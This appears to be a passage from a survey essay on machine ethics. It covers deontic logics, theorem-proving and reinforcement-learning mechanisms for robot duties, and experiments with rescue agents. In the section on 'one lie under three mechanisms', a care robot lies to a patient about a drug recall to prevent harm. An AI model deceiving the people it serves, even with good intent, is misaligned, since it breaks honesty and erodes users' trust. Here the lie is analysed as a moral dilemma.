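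Adding time to the logic helps, because once it is too late to operate, the worlds where Jones operates are no longer open to him, and he keeps quiet in the best of those that remain. But the logic then no longer implies that he ought to operate, so it doesn't represent that he is in breach. A fence that nobody can remove causes the same problem, since every available option includes it. Shea-Blymyer objects that people can reason about norms they cannot meet, and would still paint the fence white.

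### Seeing to it that something happens

"It ought to be that Mr Smith gets his pill" does not specify whether the robot, the nurse or Mr Smith should do something about it. Logics of agency add an operator for an agent *seeing to it that* something is true. The philosopher John Horty combined this operator with a ranking in 2001. As Shea-Blymyer explains, his account has five parts:

- The future is a branching tree, and each complete path through it is a *history*.
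- An action narrows down the histories that can still happen. The agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in all those that remain.
- Each history has a value, which is the same for every agent.
- One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
- An agent ought to see to it that *p* if every optimal action guarantees *p*.

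Suppose Mr Smith needs exactly one pill and the robot doesn't know whether the nurse will give it to him. The numbers below are the values of the resulting histories.

| What the robot does | The nurse would give the pill | The nurse would forget |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the pill | 0 (double dose) | 10 |
| Leaves it to the nurse | 10 | 2 (no dose) |
| Phones her, then gives the pill only if she won't | 9 | 9 |

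If the robot phones, it sees to it that Mr Smith gets exactly one pill, because he gets exactly one in both columns. If it gives him the pill, it sees to it only that he gets at least one. If the nurse were certain to forget, giving the pill would be the only optimal action, and the robot ought to see to it that he gets one.

When the nurse might either remember or forget, though, no action dominates another. Phoning is worse than giving the pill if she forgets, and worse than leaving it to her if she remembers. All three actions are therefore optimal, so the robot has no duty to phone. This is a poor result for a care robot. A designer would probably want to use the probability that she forgets, or to rule out actions with a terrible worst case.

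The agency operator lets a program record *whose* lie or killing a duty concerns. But Horty's account derives the duty from a ranking of histories, and he presented it as a form of utilitarianism. If the history in which a surgeon kills one patient to save five has the highest value, the account implies that the surgeon ought to kill the patient.

A modeller could give killing a very low value, but all agents would still share one ranking of possible histories. Suppose surgeon A can prevent surgeon B from killing only by killing somebody himself. To forbid A from killing, the ranking must place histories in which only B kills above those in which only A kills. To forbid B from killing to stop A, it must do the reverse. No ranking that depends only on who kills can forbid both, although most deontologists would. A formula containing "ought" may therefore have a thoroughly utilitarian meaning,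 which a reader can discover only by checking what makes the formula true.

### Two hospital robots and four codes

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted robots to perform only actions that a computer can prove permissible under a code that people have chosen. They argued that a proof is a better reason for trust than a series of successful tests, since a robot that has passed every test may still fail the next one. They illustrated the method with a version of Horty's logic that a computer can process.

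In their example, two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support and could, without permission, switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay giving an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. Four candidate ethical codes could govern the robots.

| Code | Robot 1 ought to | Robot 2 ought to | Can the program prove the best outcome? |
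|---|---|---|---|
| J | switch off life support | (no rule) | no |
| J* | switch off life support | delay the painkiller | no |
| O | (no rule) | not delay the painkiller | no |
| O* | not switch off life support | not delay the painkiller | yes |

The model also ranks the four possible outcomes. The best is that both patients get proper care, and the worst is that neither does. Finally, it assumes that the robots do what they are obliged to do. (Strictly, the assumption covers only "stringent" obligations, those that a robot is also obliged to make sure it has.)

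The proof for O* is short. O* includes O, which forbids Robot 2 to delay the painkiller, and also forbids Robot 1 to switch off the life support. Both robots obey, which produces the outcome that the model defines as best. Unlike J and J*, code O demands nothing bad, but it fails because it has no rule for Robot 1, so the program cannot rule out the death of the first patient.

The theorem prover shows that both patients get proper care if the robots follow O* and the description of the hospital is accurate. It does not show that O* is the right code. The codes consist of duties, but the program chooses between them only by their outcomes, using a ranking that somebody entered. It recommends O* because O* leads to the top-ranked outcome. If the hospital's managers ranked free organs and lower drug bills highest, the same procedure would recommend J*.

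In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) repeated the example in standard deontic logic. They used Hyper, a general-purpose theorem prover, to check whether the codes, O* and "it is permitted that the best outcome does not happen" could all be true together. Hyper took about 2.6 seconds, including the translation, to show that they could not. This means that the best outcome holds in every ideal world, and so *ought* to happen, but concluding that it *will* happen requires assuming that the robots obey.

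The prover may be more useful for checking rulebooks than for choosing them. The case of two robots and four codes is small enough to solve by reading the table, but when there are thousands of rules, nobody can easily see whether two of them conflict or whether a new one is redundant. Furbach and colleagues showed that Hyper can check for both problems. It detected the contradiction in the mixed translation of the theft example in under two seconds.

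Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their robots have no instructions for what to do after somebody has broken an obligation. People who work with robots will regularly break obligations, so Chisholm's problem arises again. When the program cannot derive an answer, the robots stop and consult a human, which is sensible for a decision about organs but less so when a patient is bleeding.

### Ethical theories as interchangeable modules

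Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, criticise programs in which the programmer has already done the moral reasoning. One earlier system forbade intentional killing, for example, but only because somebody had labelled particular actions "intentional killing". They divided the work among four modules:

- The *action model* contains the situation, the available actions and their effects.
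- The *causal model* works out which events are consequences of which actions.
- The *model of the Good* says which events are good or bad, and how much they count.
- The *model of the Right* contains ethical theories, which turn this information into verdicts.

The modules are written in Answer Set Programming, a language in which a program consists of logical rules. A code of conduct that prohibits killing takes two rules. The first makes an action impermissible if its consequences include a killing. The second makes an action permissible if it is not impermissible. Nobody has to label the action itself, because the causal model traces the chain from the action to the death.

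The word "not" in the second rule means that the program has failed to prove the action impermissible. If the modeller forgets to specify that a drug can kill, the program permits giving it. Bringsjord and colleagues instead let their robots act only when there is a proof that the action is permissible. Their approach is safer when the model is incomplete, but it may leave a robot unable to do anything.

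In the test case, a doctor chooses between three experimental treatments for a painful disease. The table gives the results per hundred patients, followed by some of the program's verdicts. The treatment Gamma kills thirty patients, and thirty of those it cures survive only because they receive organs from the patients it kills.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
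| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Code of conduct | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Kantian rule | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Double effect | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Act utilitarianism | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |

The doctrine of double effect forbids Alpha because it kills more people than it cures, and forbids Gamma because some of its cures depend on deaths. Act utilitarianism requires Gamma because it has the largest surplus of cures over deaths.

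Berreby and colleagues then replaced the model of the Good, which had counted curing people as good and killing them as bad. The new model counts any event involving people as good if it respects their right to life, so leaving a patient unchanged counts in a treatment's favour. Alpha now scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40. The act-utilitarian verdict changes to Alpha, and double effect permits both Alpha and Beta. The code of conduct and the Kantian rule give the same verdicts as before, because neither uses the model of the Good. Swapping modules is therefore a way to test how far a supposedly deontological rule depends on a theory of value.

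The two rules that pass this test are rather crude. A ban on causing any death would rule out most risky surgery. The Kantian rule forbids an action if it has any consequence that involves people and is not the action's aim. But someone who dies because a treatment failed was not used as a means to anything. As written, the rule would even forbid a harmless treatment that left one patient no better, since leaving him unchanged was not the aim. The double-effect rules, by contrast, check whether a harm leads to something good but not whether it is the agent's goal. Berreby and colleagues say these rules handle intention only implicitly.

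### Norms that depend on what the agent believes

A robot has to act on what it believes, but the rules so far depend on the facts. In October 2026, Engesser and Ciabattoni published a *doxastic* deontic logic, which also has operators for belief, so its norms can depend on what an agent believes or cannot rule out.

Their logic of obligation is deliberately weak. An obligation can concern only a single simple statement (or another norm), never a combination such as "post the letter or burn it", so Ross's paradox cannot arise. O*p* and F*p* can both be true without a contradiction, so the logic can describe the robot's two incompatible promises about Mr Smith's fall. The designer lists conditional norms explicitly, and a norm takes effect when its condition is true:

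if O(*q*/*p*) and *p*, then O*q*.

This also resolves the case of Chisholm's surgeon. He ought to operate but doesn't. The norm "if he operates, he ought to tell the patient" therefore has no effect, while the norm "if he doesn't operate, he is forbidden to tell the patient" takes effect. He has breached one duty and is subject to another, which is the result we want, and none of the four statements follows from the others.

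As a tradeoff, the program can infer much less. It cannot directly represent the promise to leave one of two doors unlocked, so a designer would have to write "locking the back door is forbidden if the front door is locked". It also cannot infer that an obligation to do one thing brings an obligation to do whatever that requires.

Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. The car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching, but it is forbidden to move right if a cyclist is there. Breaking the first norm carries a penalty of 1, and breaking the second carries a penalty of 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist.

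| Decision | Cost with a cyclist | Cost without a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car should stay where it is, based on the worst case its information allows. If the road is in fact clear, moving would have been better. The logic separates these two standards, so an investigator can distinguish a car that chose badly from one that chose well on poor information.

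The designer can make the two standards agree by writing the norms in terms of belief. The car ought to move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it is forbidden to move right if it cannot rule one out. Engesser and Ciabattoni proved that when norms depend only on the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are true, the best decision according to those beliefs is also the best given the facts. Finding this decision then reduces to a standard optimisation problem for which fast software exists.

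The wording of the condition determines what an uncertain car may do. "Do not move right if you *believe* there is a cyclist" would let it move, while "if you *cannot rule out* a cyclist" would stop it. Under the rewritten norms, however, a car that never checks its right-hand side can never rule out a cyclist, so it never has to make way for an ambulance and violates no norm by staying put. The logic cannot express an obligation to believe something, but a designer could add looking to the right as an action and make it obligatory. A care robot would likewise need a duty to find out whether Mr Smith has fallen, as well as a duty to call for help if it believes he has.

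### Finding duties in ordinary language

Most real norms are stated in ordinary language, in laws, hospital policies and instructions from users. Language models could help translate them into formulas, but they first have to recognise which sentences express a duty. Words such as "must" and "should" are unreliable clues because people also use them without imposing an obligation, as in "the picnic list should include sandwiches".

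Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how far language models rely on "must", "ought to", "should" and "have to" when judging whether a sentence is deontic. They used about 440 sentences on people's roles, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing, and a similar number on everyday life, such as playing with a boy's toy cars. Only the role sentences were meant to express duties. The models judged each sentence with and without one of the four expressions, and the table shows how often they classified it as deontic.

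| Model | Role, no keyword | Role, keyword | Everyday, no keyword | Everyday, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 99% | 4% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemma 9B | 90% | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 39% | 97% | 2% | 88% |

A system that used GPT-4o to extract rules would mistakenly turn "I must play with the boy's cars" into an obligation, and it would miss a technician's duty to keep samples sealed unless the text contained a keyword.

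People also respond to words like "must", but less strongly than GPT-4o does. A hundred university-educated participants rated how clearly sentences implied an obligation. Adding "must" raised their average rating of everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. For role sentences without a keyword, people gave an average of 3.11 and GPT-4o gave 0.30.

The wording of the question may explain part of the effect, since a linguist could reasonably call any sentence with "must" deontic, whether or not the duty is real. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence *mandates compliance in all cases*, GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without keywords. Other models still answered yes more often for sentences with a keyword. All of these models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current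 ones.

Examples helped considerably, reducing the average rate of "yes" answers on everyday sentences with keywords from 88% to 41% when the prompt included two sentences that expressed a duty and two that did not. The rate fell to 28% when the models also had to explain their reasoning. The models still recognised about 95% of the role sentences that contained a keyword.

To translate a duty, the program has to recognise it and identify who has it and what it depends on. An English "if" does not show whether the obligation operator O belongs inside or outside the rule. The experiments did not test this, but they included 110 stories in which something gets in the way of a duty. In one, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank, but a family emergency calls him out of town. Adding "must" made little difference to the models' answers about whether he still had to keep his promise.

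## Deciding between conflicting duties

A volunteer who misses a shift at a food bank because of a family emergency breaks a promise, but few people would say that he acts wrongly. He has a conflict of duties, and his duty to his family outweighs the promise. The care robot that promised Mr Smith's daughter that it would report his falls, and promised him that it would not, arguably faces a dilemma, in which every option wrongs someone. Whichever promise it keeps, either Mr Smith or his daughter can justly complain.

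Philosophers disagree about whether dilemmas in this strong sense exist. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) use the word more weakly, for any conflict between moral requirements, and leave open whether one of the options is right. They ask only that the machine's choice be justifiable, meaning that the reasons overall favour it. This is a sensible aim for engineers, because a robot has to do something even if the philosophical question stays open. But it doesn't give engineers a simple test of success. Dennis and Fisher point out that specifying how a machine ethics system should behave is harder when some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

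The difference between a conflict and a dilemma hardly matters at the moment of choice, since the robot must pick an option in both, but it matters more before and afterwards. The robot should not have made both promises, and it owes an explanation to whoever it lets down. Even the volunteer owes the food bank a phone call. A good mechanism should therefore choose an option and record the duty it broke. Standard deontic logic can do neither, because it treats two opposed obligations as a contradiction. The Andersons' program learns from ethicists how to weigh duties, but designers have other ways to settle a conflict.

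### Choosing the least serious breach

The simplest way to decide between conflicting duties is to rank them by seriousness. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did this in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* for the program that controls an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally uses ready-made plans that follow the Rules of the Air, and the program uses the ranking only when no such plan applies or one has failed. A separate planner then proposes new plans and labels each with the "ethical concerns" it might violate, such as colliding with people. Violating a higher-ranked concern is worse.

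To compare two plans, the program first compares the most serious concern each one violates, and prefers the plan whose worst violation is less serious. If those concerns have the same rank, it counts each plan's violations at that rank and prefers the plan with fewer. If the counts are equal too, it moves down to the next rank. Plans that match at every rank are "equally ethical".

In one test case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport worker has strayed onto the area to the right.

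| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The aircraft turns left, even though this violates two concerns and continuing violates only one. (The program listing in the paper numbers these concerns the other way round, from 4 for the aircraft itself to 1 for a manned aircraft. Under the rule as stated, those numbers would send it straight into the manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip, but it shows how much depends on a few digits.)

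In a second case, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The program then turns left, which breaks only the rule about turning right (rank 2). When the intruder matches that turn too, the program returns to base. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4), but the remaining plan, an emergency landing, carries the same risk and also violates two lower-ranked concerns. In a third case, the aircraft is low on fuel and lands on an empty public road. Landing in a field with people in it would be worse, because harming people has rank 5. Landing in a field with power lines would threaten critical infrastructure (rank 4), as landing on the road does, but would also risk hitting objects on the ground (rank 3).

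Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describes the method as an implementation of prima facie duties and gives another ranking, with killing worse than stealing and stealing worse than lying. The method resembles Ross's theory in that each concern counts until a more serious one overrides it. But Ross thought people had to judge each situation afresh, and a fixed ranking rules that out. Under such a ranking, no number of lesser violations can be as serious as a greater one. The program also records only whether a plan violates a concern, so a plan that endangers one bystander ranks equally with one that endangers twenty.

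A slight risk of a collision likewise counts as much as a near certainty, because the planner lists every concern that a plan might violate. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertain outcomes through the example of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Whether a robot should steal the insulin probably depends on how likely it is to arrive in time.

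A fixed ranking lets engineers prove what the program will do. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, which explores every state that a program can reach. In the intruder case, they let each plan either succeed or fail. They showed that whenever the aircraft violated a concern, every plan it had not yet tried would have violated one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) likewise proves that its agent chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. These proofs take the ranking and the planner's labels as given, so they would also succeed for an aircraft that ranked runway lights above people.

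*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* objects that the method assumes a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. The objection about context is fair, because the prototype treats each phase of flight as a separate context with its own ranking, and Dennis and colleagues admit that overlapping contexts could leave two concerns with no ranking between them. The objection about plans seems mistaken, since the program is designed to compare several plans.

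The prototype also records the concerns that its current plan violates. The record exists to support the proofs, but it is roughly what Ross's theory requires. After the aircraft turns left, the program still has an entry for the runway lights, which an operator could use to decide who is owed an explanation or a repair.

### Learning which reason comes first

A designer may not know in advance how to rank every pair of duties. Baum and colleagues therefore start with an empty ranking and add to it in response to criticism. They add a reasoning module to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 thesis, developed the design further and tested it.

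The agent has to deliver a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into somebody on the bridge, it may push them in. The trained agent has two rules, each linking a fact to a duty:

- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

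Duties can conflict when one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. The program then looks for an acceptable set of rules to act on, using a definition from Horty's work on reasons. A set is acceptable if it contains exactly those rules that apply, do not conflict with the set's own conclusions, and are not defeated by a higher-ranked applicable rule.

| Set of rules | With no ranking | With rescue ranked higher |
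|---|---|---|
| Do not push | acceptable | unacceptable (the rescue rule defeats it) |
| Rescue | acceptable | acceptable |
| Both | unacceptable (they clash) | unacceptable (they clash) |
| Neither | unacceptable (it omits rules that should bind) | unacceptable (it omits the rescue rule) |

With no ranking, two sets are acceptable, and the program picks one at random. The thesis compares an agent that does nothing in such a case to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally tempting piles of hay. On this account, the agent's overall obligation is to do one or the other. Random choice is reasonable when the reasons are balanced, but the program also chooses at random when it simply has no information about which reason is stronger.

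A "moral judge", either a person or another program, corrects such choices. If the agent respects the bridge rule while somebody drowns, the judge names the duty the agent should have followed and the fact that gave rise to that duty. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks that rule above the ones it acted on. It does not need to assign a numerical value to either duty, and it can leave unrelated duties unranked.

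The thesis trained an agent with a judge that put rescue first, then ran it 1,000 times on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent delivered every package and made a rescue in all 631 runs in which somebody fell in, but it also pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, the same number of times it detected a conflict. A comparison agent, trained on a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing, delivered every package, made a rescue in all 874 runs in which somebody fell in, and pushed nobody.

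The comparison agent simply waited one step for the bridge to clear, because it could still reach the drowning person in time. The reason-based agent did not consider this. It counts two duties as conflicting if no single *next* action complies with both, and it takes the duty to rescue to require the fastest route. By that test, even a harmless pause breaks the duty. The 44 pushes therefore say little about how to settle a dilemma. They came from treating a situation as a dilemma when there was a way to fulfil both duties, and a program should look for such a way before it ranks anything. (The comparison agent had also learned when and where one person would fall in, and waited there, which would not help it in a new place.)

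In a further test, the outcomes depended on chance. A collision pushed the other person into the water half the time, and a drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step. In 1,000 runs that started from the conflict, the reason-based agent rescued the drowning person in 761 and pushed somebody into the water in 456. When the chance of dying rose to 30% per step, the agent made the rescue in only 413 runs but still pushed somebody into the water in 450.

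The thesis argues that the agent's ranking is defensible because the judge did not know these probabilities. Many deontologists would still reject it. Ross thought the duty not to injure people was more stringent than the duty to help them, which suggests waiting for the bridge to clear. The case for pushing also gets weaker as the rescue becomes less likely to work. A judge could teach the opposite ranking, but then the agent would wait even if pushing were nearly harmless and waiting were fatal. Horty's framework also allows rankings that change with the circumstances, which would suit this case better than the fixed ones in the thesis.

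Learning the right ranking of reasons also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it. But the part of the program that controlled behaviour at the bridge had learned from a penalty for pushing people, so it let the agent walk onto an occupied bridge as long as the agent didn't bump into anyone. The judge therefore kept criticising the agent even though both ranked reasons the same way.

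### Pursuing a goal within a duty

Sometimes a duty conflicts with the machine's job. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) represent the job as a reward to maximise and the duty as a formula that the agent must satisfy. In their example, a care robot earns more reward for finishing its morning tasks quickly, but people also expect medicine to follow breakfast and think that someone should be allowed to linger over her coffee. It would be hard to design a single reward that balances these aims.

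The program needs a model of the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. The duty is a formula with a probability in it, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard first". The underlying logic descends from Horty's logic of agency. The algorithm then works on a policy, which specifies one action for every situation:

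1. It starts with a policy that satisfies the formula, found by making compliance as likely as possible and ignoring the reward.
2. For each situation, it discards every action that would bring the probability of compliance below the threshold.
3. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if that improves the policy.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas proved that this process always ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and that no permitted change to a single action would improve. A better policy may still exist, but the program might have to change several actions at once to reach it. On a problem with six situations, the program improved a policy worth 14.64 to one worth 26.03 before getting stuck; the best compliant policy was worth 78.71. Letting the program try random permitted actions helped it escape, but on a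 harder version of the duty it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting. Because the duty limits the search throughout, an agent that gets stuck still complies with the duty, though it does its job badly.

Conflicts between duties are a much bigger problem for this method than ties between policies. In the six-situation problem, two policies were equally good and differed in one action, so the agent could use either. But if no policy satisfies the formula, the algorithm has no starting point, and Makarova and Abbas say that they do not yet deal with conflicting norms. Their method always puts duty before reward, so a designer with two conflicting duties has to decide which becomes the formula and which becomes the reward.

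### Five agents in a simulated rescue

All of this assumes that the assigned job has no moral weight of its own. But if someone tells a rescue robot to save a particular person, and it sets off, that person may have a claim on it that a stranger lacks. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested what happens when an agent protects such a commitment separately. They call an agent that departs from its assigned task for moral reasons a "moral rebel".

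Each of the 1,000 scenarios takes place on a 20 × 20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells, and a safe haven in one corner. A user assigns the agent one victim. The agent must pick up each victim within 45 units of time, can carry two at once, and considers extra rescues only within five cells. Entering a hazard cell always violates a norm. In one version of the experiment, it also takes six units of time instead of one, and in the other it takes no extra time.

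All five agents start with the same plan to fetch the assigned victim. They differ in when they "repair" it along the way:

- The *amoral* agent never changes its plan.
- The *utilitarian* agent considers a detour to any nearby victim who is not in a hazard zone. If picking up that victim would raise its utility, it makes the detour and then rebuilds the rest of its plan.
- The *deontic* agent compares its next step with the alternatives. If another step leads to a situation that the norm ranks higher, it takes that step and leaves the rest of the plan alone. It never makes extra rescues.
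- The *utilitarian-deontic* agent makes detours that raise its utility, but only if they respect the norm against hazards.
- The *dutiful* agent adds a further condition: it must still be able to reach the assigned victim in time. It makes at most one extra rescue.

The utility of a situation is

*U* = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time.

If a victim, Sheila, is four clear cells away, picking her up adds 50 for carrying her and subtracts 4 for time, so the utilitarian agent goes to her. If the assigned victim, John, would die before the agent reached Sheila, his death would subtract another 100 and the agent would stay on course. But the calculation stops when the agent picks Sheila up, so John's death does not count if the detour causes him to die a moment later. Because the agent is a very short-sighted utilitarian, its results are weak evidence against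 utilitarianism in general.

The table shows the proportion of scenarios in which each agent saved its assigned victim.

| Agent | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time | Entered hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 | yes |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 0.633 | yes |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 | never |
| Utilitarian-deontic | relatively low | 0.507 | never |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 | never |

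When crossing hazards took extra time, the deontic agent saved its assigned victim more often than the amoral agent, which only pursued the assigned task. The norm against hazards kept the deontic agent off slow ground, so obeying it partly served the task. Suppose the direct route to the assigned victim, John, takes 30 moves, four of them through hazards that take six units of time each. The route takes 26 + 24 = 50 units, and John dies. A detour of 38 clear moves reaches him with time to spare. When Muñoz-Avila and colleagues removed the time penalty, the amoral agent saved every assigned victim, while the deontic agent still failed in about 19% of scenarios.

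Those failures are probably the clearest conflicts of duty in the experiment. Five randomly placed hazard zones cover about 18% of the grid on average, after allowing for overlaps. That is close enough to 19% to suggest that most of the lost victims were inside a hazard zone, which the agent would not enter. It had to break either the norm or its commitment, and it always broke the commitment. The utilitarian-deontic and dutiful agents have the same absolute ban. In the version without the time penalty, entering a hazard did no harm in the simulation, so the ban led to deaths and protected nobody. Ross would surely have had the agent enter. A real fire is different, because a robot lost in the flames cannot save anyone else.

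### Keeping a commitment

The dutiful and utilitarian-deontic agents both always obeyed the prohibition. Without the time penalty, however, the dutiful agent saved its assigned victim in 81% of scenarios and the utilitarian-deontic agent in only 51%. An agent can therefore respect every prohibition and still abandon the person it set out to save. The amoral agent, by contrast, walked through every hazard in its way but never abandoned its assigned victim. A designer who wants an agent to keep its commitments as well as obey prohibitions therefore has to program both requirements.

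The dutiful agent looks ahead to check whether it can keep its commitment, and refuses a detour to Sheila if it would then reach John too late. Once John is safely on board, it has no reason to refuse a detour and can help a third victim, Max. An action value for "make a detour" could not express this, because the same detour is wrong before the agent has reached John and right once it has.

The commitment did not reduce the number of lives saved overall. Without the time penalty, the dutiful agent saved an average of 1.540 people per scenario, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a dutiful agent, but it makes the experiment a weak test of whether commitments matter in themselves, because copying the dutiful agent would be a good strategy here even for an agent designed only to maximize the number of survivors.

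A better test would be a case in which abandoning John saves two other people. The dutiful agent would still go to John, because the difference in utility matters only if he remains reachable. Some deontologists would agree, but a threshold deontologist might object if abandoning John saved two hundred people, and the dutiful agent would go to him even then. In effect, it uses a fixed ranking like the one in the unmanned aircraft, with the ban on hazards first, the commitment second and everyone else's rescue third.

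### One lie under three mechanisms

Suppose Mr Smith has taken his heart medicine, forgotten about it, and now reaches for a second dose that could make him seriously ill. The robot tells him the truth, but he doesn't believe it. He would believe the robot if it said, falsely, that the pharmacy had recalled the bottle. The robot cannot take the bottle away and nobody else is near enough to help, so it must either lie to him or let him come to harm.

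| Mechanism | What the designer supplies | Verdict | If neither duty has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of seriousness | harming people ranked worse than lying | lie | the plans are equally ethical |
| Learned ranking of reasons | two rules and a judge who puts safety first | lie, once the judge has corrected it | choose at random |
| Goal limited by a duty | his health as the reward, honesty as the formula | tell the truth | no policy satisfies both, so the method cannot start |

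The mechanisms give different results only because of what the designer supplied. If a Kantian ranked lying as the worst concern in the first mechanism, or acted as the judge in the second and taught the robot that honesty comes first, the robot would tell the truth. With the third, the robot would lie if the designer made preventing harm the formula and rewarded honesty. None of the mechanisms determines which duty is weightier, so choosing one does not settle the moral question.

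The three mechanisms differ in how well they handle a slightly different case. If the second dose would only give Mr Smith a mild headache, a fixed order still favours the lie, unless the designer has listed mild and serious harm as separate concerns. The reason-based robot would also lie at first. The judge could then teach it a separate rule for serious danger, and rank honesty above the old rule and below the new one. If its formula required honesty with certainty, the third mechanism would tell the truth however much harm the lie could prevent.

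A formula with a lower threshold can permit a lie just because the situation that prompts it is rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Mr Smith will ever reach for a second dose, and the formula requires the robot to avoid lying with probability at least 0.85. A policy of lying to him every time this happened would satisfy the formula, because the robot would still have a 90% chance of never lying. (The published algorithm would not find this policy, because it rechecks the probability in each situation, and once he reaches for the bottle, lying reduces the probability of avoiding a lie to zero.) A deontologist who permits the lie would do so because Mr Smith is in serious danger, and the rarity of the situation would not justify it.

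The mechanisms also leave different records. The robot with a fixed order can store the lie as a violated concern, and the reason-based robot can list honesty among the reasons that applied but were overridden. Both therefore have the information they need to tell Mr Smith the truth once the bottle is out of reach, if someone gives them a duty to do so. The third robot told him the truth, and he took the second dose. Its record shows a lower reward but no broken duty, because its designer never entered his safety as a duty.

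## Rewriting duties as values to maximise

A robot with honesty as its formula and Mr Smith's health as its reward represents duty and benefit separately. Its designer could instead combine them in one utility function, which subtracts points for a lie and adds points for his health, and have the robot do whatever scores highest. This would be convenient because most planning and learning software already maximises a number. Philosophers call the general project *consequentialising*. They take a theory that judges acts by duty and look for a ranking of outcomes on which "do whatever has the best outcome" gives the same verdicts.

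### Numbers for any ranking

For a single choice, it is easy to find numbers that match a theory's ranking of the options. If a theory ranks telling Mr Smith the truth above staying silent, and staying silent above lying, each option can be scored by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. The scores are then 3, 2 and 1. This method works for any finite list of options, as long as the ranking compares every pair and contains no cycles.

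But these scores only record verdicts that somebody had already reached, so the programmer would need new verdicts before scoring the next choice. A useful function has to assign values to outcomes, keep those values when other options appear or disappear, and produce verdicts on cases that nobody has ranked.

*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes the standard method for constructing such a function, which James Dreier gave in 1993. Whatever matters in the theory is counted among the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, that consequence takes priority over all others. An outcome must therefore include everything that would be true if the agent acted, even the act itself.

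Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies the recipe to the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, as laid down in the Ten Commandments. The rewritten theory ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which the agent breaks none. Both theories forbid murder, the original because God forbids it and the rewritten one because its outcome ranks lower.

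That difference may not matter for a machine that only has to behave well, but it matters once someone asks the machine for its reasons. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, though other versions fit less easily. They add that even when a model gets the right answers, it can remain unclear whether it captures the motivation behind the theory.

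### Whose killings count, and when

Suppose an agent can prevent five killings only by killing one person. In one version of the case, someone else will commit the five killings. In the other, the agent itself will commit them tomorrow because of a software fault that it cannot otherwise repair. The function subtracts one point for each killing it counts.

| What the function counts | Someone else would kill five | The agent would kill five tomorrow |
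|---|---|---|
| Every killing | kill (−1 beats −5) | kill (−1 beats −5) |
| The agent's own killings | refrain (0 beats −1) | kill (−1 beats −5) |
| Killings the agent commits now | refrain (0 beats −1) | refrain (0 beats −1) |

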